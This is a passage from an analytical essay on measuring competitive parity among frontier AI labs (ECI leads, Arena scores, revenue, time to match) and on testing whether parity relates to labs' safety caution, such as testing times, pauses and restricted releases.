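| Enter below 2 points, leave at 3 | 24 Feb to 7 Oct 2025; 11 Dec 2025 to 23 Apr 2026; from 9 Jun 2026 | 57% | 31% |
| Enter below 3 points, leave at 4 | 22 Oct to 17 Dec 2024; 24 Feb 2025 to 23 Apr 2026; from 9 Jun 2026 | 76% | 81% |
| Enter below 5 points, leave at 6 | 24 Sep to 17 Dec 2024; from 20 Jan 2025 | 93% | 93% |
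| Overlapping intervals | 12 Sep to 17 Dec 2024; from 20 Jan 2025 | 95% | 66% |

Using the same index, an analyst could therefore report that the labs were at parity for a third of the period or for nearly all of it, depending on the threshold. At 14 points a year, thresholds of two, three and five points equal about seven, eleven and nineteen weeks of progress. The five-point threshold is hard to defend because it includes a lead longer than the time rivals usually took to match a record. It also produces almost no variation. Even OpenAI's lead of nearly five points in April 2026 counts as parity, because a parity period already under way ends only when the lead reaches six points.

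The separate exit threshold matters most in two places. With a single two-point threshold, the June data give six stretches of parity, lasting 6, 29, 63, 84, 7 and 7 days. Two leads of 2.18 points each separate the second and third stretches, in the spring of 2025. With an exit threshold of three points, those stretches merge into one period, and the six-day stretch in December 2024 disappears because it is too short.

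Revisions also affect the two-point rule more than the others. In the September data, GPT-5 leads Grok 4 by 3.09 points instead of 2.90, which ends the first long period in August 2025 instead of October. GPT-5.2 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 2.01 points instead of 1.29, so parity doesn't resume in December. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead grows to 3.57 points, and the second long period shrinks from 133 days to 28.

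Defining parity by overlapping intervals gives the least stable set of dated periods. In the June data, the only clear lead is o1's over Google from 17 December 2024 to 20 January 2025, and it exists only if OpenAI is compared with the second-ranked lab alone. Anthropic's best model scored lower than Google's, but its interval extended higher, to 141.0, and so overlapped o1's, which began at 140.1. If overlap with any rival counted as parity, the labs would have been at parity on all 642 days.

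With the much narrower September intervals, clear leads cover 219 days instead of 34. A single poorly measured rival could still hide one of these leads. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scores 143.8 in the September edition, six points below GPT-5 Pro, but its interval extends to 157.8. A lab should not be counted as closer to the leader because its model's score is less certain.

### The periods that survive

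Only one long parity period appears under all four rules and in both editions. It runs from 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. During those 164 days the lead never exceeded 2.2 points in the June data or 2.5 in the September data. If o3 counts from its announcement, the period starts on 5 June under the two-point rule, so the nine weeks from then until GPT-5's release are the best supported.

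Two later periods have weaker support. The labs were level from 5 February to 5 March 2026 under every rule, but in the September data the two-point version lasts exactly 28 days, so a 30-day minimum would remove it. Another period began on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The June data end a week later, which is too soon to tell whether it would last. In the September data, Anthropic leads by 0.8 points, and the lead stays at that size until at least 1 September.

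o1 had the clearest lead, from 17 December 2024 to 20 January 2025. The lead was above seven points in both editions, and none of the four rules counts it as parity when comparing OpenAI with the second lab. It lasted 34 days, until DeepSeek-R1 cut it to about three points. o1 kept the record for another two months, but its lead was much smaller for most of that time.

Whether the remaining dates count as parity depends on the rule. Autumn 2025 counts under the three-point rule but not the two-point rule. OpenAI's lead from 23 April to 9 June 2026 ends parity under the two-point and three-point rules but not the five-point rule. Researchers studying how labs behave during parity should treat these periods as disputed, or at least report results with and without them.

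### Four measures on one calendar

To compare measures, the table below records whether the leading labs were at parity on the 15th of each month. The thresholds are:

- **ECI lead:** enter below three points and leave at four, using the June data.
- **Time to match:** under 78 days, the time in which the frontier gains three ECI points at 14 points a year. Each month takes the value for the model that held the record on the 15th.
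- **Arena:** under 12 points on the text leaderboard.
- **Run rate:** the smaller of OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures is at least 80 per cent of the larger.

| Months | ECI lead | Time to match | Arena text | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep to Oct 2024 | lead | lead | no figure | lead |
| Nov to Dec 2024 | parity | lead | no figure | lead |
| Jan to Feb 2025 | lead | lead | parity in Feb | lead |
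| Mar to Sep 2025 | parity | lead | no figure | lead |
| Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | parity | parity | no figure | lead |
| Mar to Apr 2026 | parity | lead | parity in Mar | unclear |
| May 2026 | lead | unclear | no figure | unclear |
| Jun 2026 | parity | unclear | no figure | lead |

Two values in the time-to-match column come from the full table of scores. DeepSeek-R1 was the first rival model to match o1-mini, after 130 days, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first to match o3-pro, after 161 days. April 2025 counts as a lead because Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for only 22 days, less than the minimum length. May and June 2026 are unclear because no rival had matched GPT-5.5 Pro when the June data ended.

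The two ECI columns, size of lead and time to match, differ most in the summer of 2025. Grok 4 was less than a point behind o3-pro, but no rival equalled o3-pro until November, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. With a lead that small, OpenAI could have been under pressure from xAI that July, even though xAI never matched o3-pro while o3-pro was the best model.

The run-rate column has gaps because OpenAI disclosed little. In February 2026, Anthropic's run rate was at most 70 per cent of OpenAI's, assuming OpenAI's had not fallen since the new year. By the end of June, OpenAI's was at most about two-thirds of Anthropic's. The two must have been at parity around the time Anthropic overtook OpenAI, but the figures don't show when that parity started or how long it lasted. The entries for the months before December 2024 are based on the assumption that OpenAI's large lead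 at the end of that year wasn't new.

The Arena figures here cover only two months. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was within about five points of the best American model, so the gap between the leader and its nearest rival was at most about five points. In March 2026, Anthropic led xAI by eight points. A full calendar would need saved copies of the leaderboard for every month. It would still lag behind release dates because, as IT之家 notes, Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes.

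Later snapshots suggest that Arena and the ECI often disagree. In August 2026 both showed parity. In September the lead on Arena was six points or less, but OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra led the ECI by about five points. In mid-November Google led Arena's text leaderboard by 15 points, while OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on the ECI later that month. Including February 2025 and March 2026, the two measures agreed in two of the five months compared.

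Two measures can also give a period the same label but differ on which labs it applies to. In March 2026, Arena showed parity between Anthropic and xAI, while the ECI showed parity between OpenAI and Anthropic. Arena's text and web-development leaderboards also had different leaders that November, so an analyst has to choose one leaderboard in advance and stay with it.

### Agreement by chance

Harding and Pagan used a simple measure of whether two economies move together, the share of time that both are in the same phase. The same calculation works for parity calendars, but a high share can be misleading when one state is much more common than the other. Suppose two unrelated measures each show parity in 80 per cent of months. They will both show parity in 64 per cent of months by chance and both show a lead in 4 per cent, so they will agree 68 per cent of the time. In general, if the shares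 of months in parity are p and q:

Expected agreement by chance = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The next table compares this figure with the actual agreement, using only months in which both measures have a clear result.

| Pair of measures | Months compared | Months in agreement | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI lead and time to match | 20 | 9 | 45% | 35% |
| ECI lead and run rate | 19 | 4 | 21% | 21% |
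| Time to match and run rate | 18 | 13 | 72% | 72% |
| ECI lead and Arena | 2 | 1 | 50% | too few months |
| Time to match and Arena | 2 | 0 | 0% | too few months |
| Run rate and Arena | 1 | 0 | 0% | too few months |

Run rate shows a lead in every month compared, so its agreement with any other measure is just the share of months in which that measure shows a lead. Its 72 per cent agreement with time to match, the highest of any pair, is therefore not evidence that the two measures identify the same periods of parity.

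The ECI lead and time to match agree on nine of the 20 months, slightly more than chance would predict. Five months count as parity by time to match, and all five are among the 16 that count as parity by ECI lead. Nine is the most months on which the two measures could agree given those totals, but five months drawn at random from the 20 would all be ECI parity months 28 per cent of the time. The two measures also use the same scores, so even perfect agreement would not be independent confirmation.

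The threshold affects agreement as much as the timing does. If parity means a time to match below 90 days instead of 78, the number of parity months on this measure rises from five to nine, because rivals took 84 days to match o3 and another 84 to match GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement with the ECI lead then rises from 45 to 65 per cent, compared with the 47 per cent expected by chance.

Consecutive months are also not independent observations. The ECI calendar changes state only five times in the whole period, so 20 months contain far less information than 20 independent observations would. An ordinary significance test on these shares would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The data show that run rate and ECI scores produced different calendars, but they are too limited to show how closely any two measures move together in general.

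### Adding a third lab

The calendars so far require only two labs to be close, and the two can change during a period. OpenAI was first or second throughout the long parity period that the three-point rule finds from February 2025 to April 2026. The other place belonged to Anthropic, then Google, then xAI, then Google and then Anthropic again. Anyone studying one pair of labs needs a separate calendar for that pair. OpenAI and Anthropic were within the three-point rule for only 30 per cent of the 642 days, compared with 76 per cent for the best two labs:

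| Who has to be close | Parity periods in the June data | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| Best two labs, whoever they are | 22 Oct to 17 Dec 2024; 24 Feb 2025 to 23 Apr 2026; from 9 Jun 2026 | 76% |
| Best three labs | 9 Jul to 18 Nov 2025; 5 Feb to 23 Apr 2026 | 33% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 22 Oct to 17 Dec 2024; 24 Feb to 16 Apr 2025; 5 Feb to 23 Apr 2026; from 9 Jun 2026 | 30% |

Requiring a third lab to be close cuts the total by more than half and moves the main period of 2025 from February to July, when Grok 4 joined models from OpenAI and Google near the top. It also removes the period that began in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart but Google was more than six points behind.

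An analyst can instead count every lab within three points of the leader, including the leader itself. The leader was alone on 31 per cent of days, and the count was three or more on 17 per cent. It was highest from 17 February to 5 March 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were eventually all within 1.6 points. This count uses more of the data than a yes-or-no calendar, but each additional lab adds another uncertain score. xAI's inclusion depends on Grok 4.20, which was 1.6 points behind the leader in Epoch AI's June data, with an interval more than 12 points wide. In the September data it was 4.1 points behind, which reduced the group from four labs to three.

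## How the choice of measure changes conclusions about caution

Analysts can test the prediction that parity makes labs careless by comparing parity calendars with what the labs did. Holding a model back counts against the prediction if the lab was level with a rival, but fits it if the lab had a comfortable lead. The calendars differ on when the labs were level, so the same decision can count against the prediction under one calendar and fit it under another. Analysts have almost as much choice among indicators of caution.

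### Indicators and their sources

The time from finished training to release seems the most direct indicator of caution, but labs rarely publish when they finished a model, and "finished" has more than one meaning. In *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, an online forum thread, a commenter estimates that GPT-4 reached the public seven months after the end of pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. The same reasoning gives two, five, six or nine months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Dario Amodei had said only that it was trained nine to 12 months earlier, and Anthropic had released two versions under that name. He also didn't specify whether he meant pretraining or the later stages that shape a model's behaviour.

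System cards and testers' own reports sometimes give how long outside testers had access to a model. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help, and spot-checked them. The list omits models whose developers published no duration. A tester who receives a model seven days before launch may have fewer than seven days to test it, and the version tested may differ from the one released.

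Safety documents are easier to date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on 9 July 2026, the day the models became generally available. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) mentions an earlier limited preview, so the card was late if the preview counts as the release, unless an earlier card accompanied it. A card published on time may still contain little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers with no account of how the model was tested. A model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how thoroughly it was documented, and the use of safety terms depended more on who had developed the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only seven developers disclosed the stages of a release, and only seven disclosed the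 level of risk they would consider unacceptable.

Restricted access and pauses are the most visible indicators, because labs announce them. Their absence is harder to interpret. After OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that was true, Anthropic's decision to carry on doesn't show that it was less careful. The Chinese business news site Yicai (2026) reported doubts about whether OpenAI's pause showed caution. Some online commenters suspected that labs might start to blame safety when a training run had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference.

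### Testing times compared with the ECI lead

For eight models, miclchen's list gives a testing time that fits within a single row of the ECI calendar. The testers were METR, SecureBio (which specialises in biological risks) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The last column shows the gap between the top two labs when testing began, based on Epoch AI's June data.

| Model | Testers and time | Testing began | ECI lead |
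|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR, about a week | February 2025 | 3.0 |
| o3 | METR, 15 days | probably late March 2025 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | METR, three weeks | July 2025 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, under a week | September 2025 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, two weeks | November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, eight days | November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI, three working days | early 2026 | 1.3 |
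| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, eight days | April 2026 | 2.4 |

The rank correlation between lead and testing time is −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models. If parity shortened testing, the models with the smallest leads would have the shortest testing times. GPT-5 had the smallest lead and the longest test, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-smallest lead and the shortest test.

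Testing time varies more with the developer than with the lead. Every OpenAI model in the table had at least eight days of testing, and every Anthropic model had at most eight. Even this difference may reflect which testers published their times. Still, if Anthropic happened to launch more often during parity, a study that pooled the labs would find shorter tests during parity even if neither company changed its testing habits.

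The tests were all short. A European Union code of practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. Only GPT-5's testers could have had access for that long, and their active work took three weeks. The testing group Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

### The nearest studies

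No published study appears to relate frontier labs' caution to how close their rivals were. The closest evidence is a race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When a player had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, so a lead did not reliably make people careful. Winners also tended to play Unsafe more often than losers. Unsafe moves advance a player faster, so a player's position partly reflects earlier risks, which is also a problem for any study of real labs.

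*Racing to Release* (2026) has field data on crowding, but the data cover derivative models, which developers make by adapting someone else's open model. A derivative released alongside many others from the same base got less recognition from the community. The study did not measure safety.

Other results come from theory. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though its headline sounds like an observation of companies. In some versions of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab devotes a smaller share of its computing power to capability research as more labs join, yet total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. Counting precautions lab by lab could therefore suggest growing restraint while the industry became more dangerous.

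Researchers should not use the figures in EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* to fill the gap in evidence unless someone finds the original data. *Racing Dynamics* claims that safety evaluations became 68 to 87 per cent shorter after the launch of ChatGPT. It attributes its own figures only to an "existing knowledge base page", and some don't follow from the weeks it lists. For example, a fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks is about 64 per cent at the midpoints, not 68 to 70. It also claims support from what it calls a RAND estimate of 40 to 60 per cent, but that range lies entirely below its own.

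### Classifying decisions from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

A lab chooses its precautions before it launches a model, so the relevant gap is the one before that decision. OpenAI, for example, began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. GPT-4 then led the ECI for 352 days, so an analyst who used the gap after launch would record a careful lab with a huge lead. But nobody outside OpenAI could see that lead during the testing. The ECI's record holders begin with GPT-4, and the Arena and revenue series start later, so an analyst can't classify this decision with any of these measures.

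Whether GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fits the prediction that labs are less cautious when they are level depends on the measure. Press reports that summer claimed that OpenAI had completed its final safety tests in about a week. When outside testing began in early March, Anthropic's best model was about one ECI point ahead of OpenAI's, so the labs were level in capability and the rushed tests fit the prediction. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about six times Anthropic's by the end of that year, and the gap was probably wide in May too. Measured by revenue, OpenAI was therefore probably far ahead when it rushed the tests, which doesn't fit the prediction.

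The conclusions also depend on the indicator of caution. According to miclchen, outsiders had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch, far longer than any test in the table above. An analyst who counts those months would call the launch fairly careful, which would reverse both conclusions.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and testing nearly final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

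These accounts do not date a particular decision. If the complaint was about o3, OpenAI was 2.2 points behind Google for the last three weeks before release, after leading Anthropic by 0.9. That counts as parity under the rule with an entry threshold of two points and an exit threshold of three, but not under a single two-point cut-off. The complaint may instead have been about o3-mini. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes one outside group's tests, which ran from 21 to 29 January 2025 and ended two days before release. OpenAI had led by 7.6 points until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. If OpenAI set the schedule before then, it chose a short test while it had the clearest lead in the calendar.

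The interpretation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro release depends on whose gap is measured and when. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic were then 0.9 points apart, so the frontier was at parity. But Google had been more than seven points behind OpenAI in December and was still at least three behind in February, so its haste looks like that of a lab trying to catch up. The new model put Google 2.2 points in front, so if the gap is measured after the release, the haste looks like that of a leader.

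The length of the delay also depends on which release date is used. Epoch AI dates the version it tested to 9 April, which would make the card only about a week late. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes outside testers working on a 6 May preview, six weeks after the first release, though it also mentions tests of earlier versions.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners is easier to date. Anthropic's best public model was then 2.4 ECI points behind OpenAI's in the June data and 3.6 behind in the September edition, so a single three-point cut-off puts the labs at parity on the June scores but not on the September ones. On Arena, Anthropic was eight points ahead of xAI, which counts as parity. The restriction therefore counts against the prediction on Arena and the June scores. But Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could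 do, and if the model put it well ahead, as METR's results suggest it might have, Anthropic took this precaution while it was leading.

A lab may also restrict a model for reasons largely unrelated to its competitive position. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems, using scores from five AI models including Mythos Preview. In this contest, attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26 if only defenders get the newest model, because attackers remain a generation behind. The benefit depends on that gap, so it would shrink if a rival openly released an equally capable model. Parity could therefore discourage restricted releases even among labs that care only about preventing attacks.

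### OpenAI's holds of August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of Astra until it had adequate safeguards against the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had made such a commitment before. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered.

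OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by The Verge, dates that halt to 20 September. Within days, OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

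The next table shows OpenAI's position before the 7 August announcement and before the September halt. The August Arena scores come from Mehr News and are about two weeks too late, but no closer ones are available.

| Measure | Before 7 August | Before 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Level with Anthropic | About five points ahead |
| Arena text | 26 points behind Anthropic | Probably behind |
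| Artificial Analysis index | No figure | Tied with Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-3, official set-up | Behind Anthropic | Far ahead, 62.7% to 30.2% |
| Revenue | 58% of Anthropic's | Probably at parity |

On the ECI, the August slowdown counts against the prediction, because OpenAI took this precaution even though a rival was less than a point away. The September halt counts in favour, because OpenAI by then had a five-point lead, enough to allow some delay. On the Artificial Analysis index, the September halt counts against the prediction, because the two labs were tied. The slowdown and the halt came six weeks apart, and they are classified differently on the ECI because OpenAI released Astra in between.

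Arena and revenue raise a different problem, because OpenAI was well behind on both in August. According to Yicai, OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. A slowdown by a distant second fits the prediction that labs are careful when they are far apart, but it contradicts the prediction that labs take more risks when they fall behind, as players in the experiment tended to. A study that records only parity and non-parity cannot distinguish between these predictions.

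In August, OpenAI was either well behind or slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-3, depending on two settings. With the official set-up, its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored much lower than Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the test had put its model at a disadvantage. One setting lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condenses long records of what it has done. With both enabled, OpenAI claimed a higher score than Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that are open to every customer but not software built for the test.

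Its large lead on the test appeared only with Astra's score on 3 September, so using that score to classify the August decision would repeat the mistake of measuring the gap after release. The test was also too hard that spring to separate the labs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. An analyst who relied on those scores would have found near-perfect parity in April, when OpenAI had a five-point lead on the ECI.

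OpenAI could nonetheless be considered the leader in August because it already had Astra, which later scored about five ECI points above Claude Opus 5. If OpenAI knew roughly how good Astra was, it was deciding what to do with an advantage, and the August slowdown also supports the prediction. But this means comparing OpenAI's unreleased model with its rivals' released ones, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what unreleased models Anthropic had at the time.

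The size of the precautions is also uncertain. Altman expected the pause in reinforcement learning to affect later releases rather than the next one, and Astra began rolling out 27 days after the first announcement. Incidents and regulation also drive caution. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connected the August pause to the Hugging Face break-in. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release could slow the whole industry.

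A clearer case came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards and denied that any incident had caused it. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the ECI and within 20 per cent of each other in revenue, so this precaution counts against the prediction on both measures. But Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its stock-market listing 11 days earlier, which may have made a delay easier to afford. Smaller research projects also continued and would recover some of the lost time.

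### How a delay changes the measured lead

Because public scores depend on release dates, a lab that spends longer on safety looks less capable than it is. If both labs' models improve at the same steady rate,

Public lead = true lead − rate of progress × (leader's delay − rival's delay),

where each delay again runs from readiness to release.

Suppose two labs are equally capable and their models improve by 14 ECI points a year. One lab releases each model after a month, while the other tests for longer and releases after four months. The faster lab will appear to lead by 3.5 points. With a three-point threshold, an analyst will record a period without parity in which one lab was very careful. The extra testing created the gap, but the result will appear to support the prediction that labs are more careful when they are not at parity.

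The bias can also go the other way. If the careful lab is truly four points ahead, its three-month delay cuts its public lead to half a point. The analyst will then record a careful lab at parity, which counts against the prediction that labs are less careful at parity, even though this lab had a comfortable lead. Caution can therefore make parity look more or less common, depending on which lab delays.

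Actual delays can be large relative to a parity threshold. The 75-day gap in OpenAI's top line around the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra equals 2.9 points at the trend rate, nearly all of a three-point threshold. Anthropic's six-week delay equals 1.6 points, but it affects a model that had not begun pretraining, so any effect on public scores would come well into 2027. A study covering only the months around the announcement would miss that effect.

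Using the gap before each decision removes the effect of that decision's delay but not of earlier delays. A lab that always tests for three extra months will always start from a lower public score, so this habit will look like a response to its position.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to date each model by the end of its training instead of its release, so that later testing doesn't affect the measured gap. But the two-to-nine-month range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how poorly outsiders know these dates, and the error is larger than most leads. The fix would also have failed in 2026, because the most important precautions came before training ended. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and Anthropic postponed pretraining, and both decisions delayed the end of training.

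Another approach is to leave out the careful lab's scores and measure how fast its rivals are improving. Anthropic's best ECI score rose from 156.3 in mid-April 2026 to 161.0 on 9 June, a gain of 4.7 points in 54 days, compared with about two on trend. OpenAI therefore faced a fast-moving rival before its August decision, and it could not have changed those numbers by delaying Astra. But a lab can improve quickly and still be far behind, so this measures competitive pressure rather than parity. The rival's scores also depend on how cautious the rival is.

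Better data would help more than either method. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that labs publish two durations for each new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review defined in advance. Knowing when each model was ready, an analyst could measure parity among finished models and count later testing separately as caution. A safety pause during training would still lengthen the time to build, so labs would have to report such pauses separately.

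### How little eight events can show

Suppose a researcher finds eight releases, four hasty ones that all came during parity and four careful ones that all came during clear leads. Only one of the 70 ways to choose which four releases fall during parity produces this pattern. Fisher's exact test also includes the equally extreme reverse pattern, so p = 2/70, or 0.029, which is below the conventional limit of 0.05.

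If a small revision of the scores moves one careful release into parity, three events remain outside parity, all of them careful. There are 56 ways to choose three events from eight. Four of those choices contain only careful releases and four contain only hasty ones, so p rises to 8/56, or 0.143, and a publishable result becomes unconvincing. With 12 events split six and six, one such move would leave p at 0.015, but two would raise it to 0.061.

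Trying several measures makes a chance association with caution more likely. If four measures were unrelated to caution and to one another, the probability that at least one would show a perfect association by luck would be about 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single measure.

The real events are less tidy than the invented ones:

| Decision | Usual reading | ECI lead before it | Revenue before it |
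|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's final tests, 2024 | Haste | About 1 | OpenAI far ahead |
| o3's tests, 2025 | Haste | 2.2 | OpenAI far ahead |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, 2025 | Haste | 0.9 | OpenAI far ahead |
| Mythos Preview's restriction, April 2026 | Caution | 2.4 | Unclear |
| OpenAI's slowdown, August 2026 | Caution | Under 1 | Anthropic far ahead |
| OpenAI's halt, September 2026 | Caution | About 5 | Probably at parity |
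| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Caution | 0 | At parity |

With a three-point ECI threshold, all three hasty decisions came during parity, but so did three of the four careful ones. Measuring parity by revenue gives the reverse of what the prediction implies, since none of the hasty decisions came during parity, while two of the three careful ones that can be classified did.

Neither pattern deserves much weight. Every hasty decision in the table dates from 2024 or 2025 and every careful one from 2026, so anything that changed around the start of 2026 will appear associated with caution. Both the revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic and the models' ability to break into computer systems changed around then. The table also leaves out all the ordinary releases, because its events are ones that became well known when journalists found them alarming or surprising.

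### What a study should report

A study should start with every major release and announced pause by a fixed set of labs, whether or not it made the news. For each one, it should give the date of the decision and the evidence for that date. Where only a range is known, as with the tests behind the Financial Times report, it should classify the event using both the earliest and latest dates. It should also give the gap between the best two labs and the deciding lab's distance from the leader, with a sign to show who was ahead, and note whether the deciding lab already had a stronger unreleased model.

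Release dates need the same care. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when a given type of user could first run it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights 11 days later. For a closed model such as GPT-5.6, a study should also record when any limited preview began.

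Researchers should choose the caution indicator before they look at the gaps. They should mainly compare each lab with its own past behaviour, so that a lasting difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing arrangements is not mistaken for an effect of parity. It would also help to record how dangerous the lab believed each model to be, since a model at OpenAI's Critical level requires precautions that a weaker one does not.

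The results should cover every measure and threshold tried, using both the scores available at the time and the latest ones. A list of the events that support the prediction under some of these choices and count against it under others would be more informative than another p-value. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 slowdown counts against the prediction on the ECI but supports it if Astra's later score is included.
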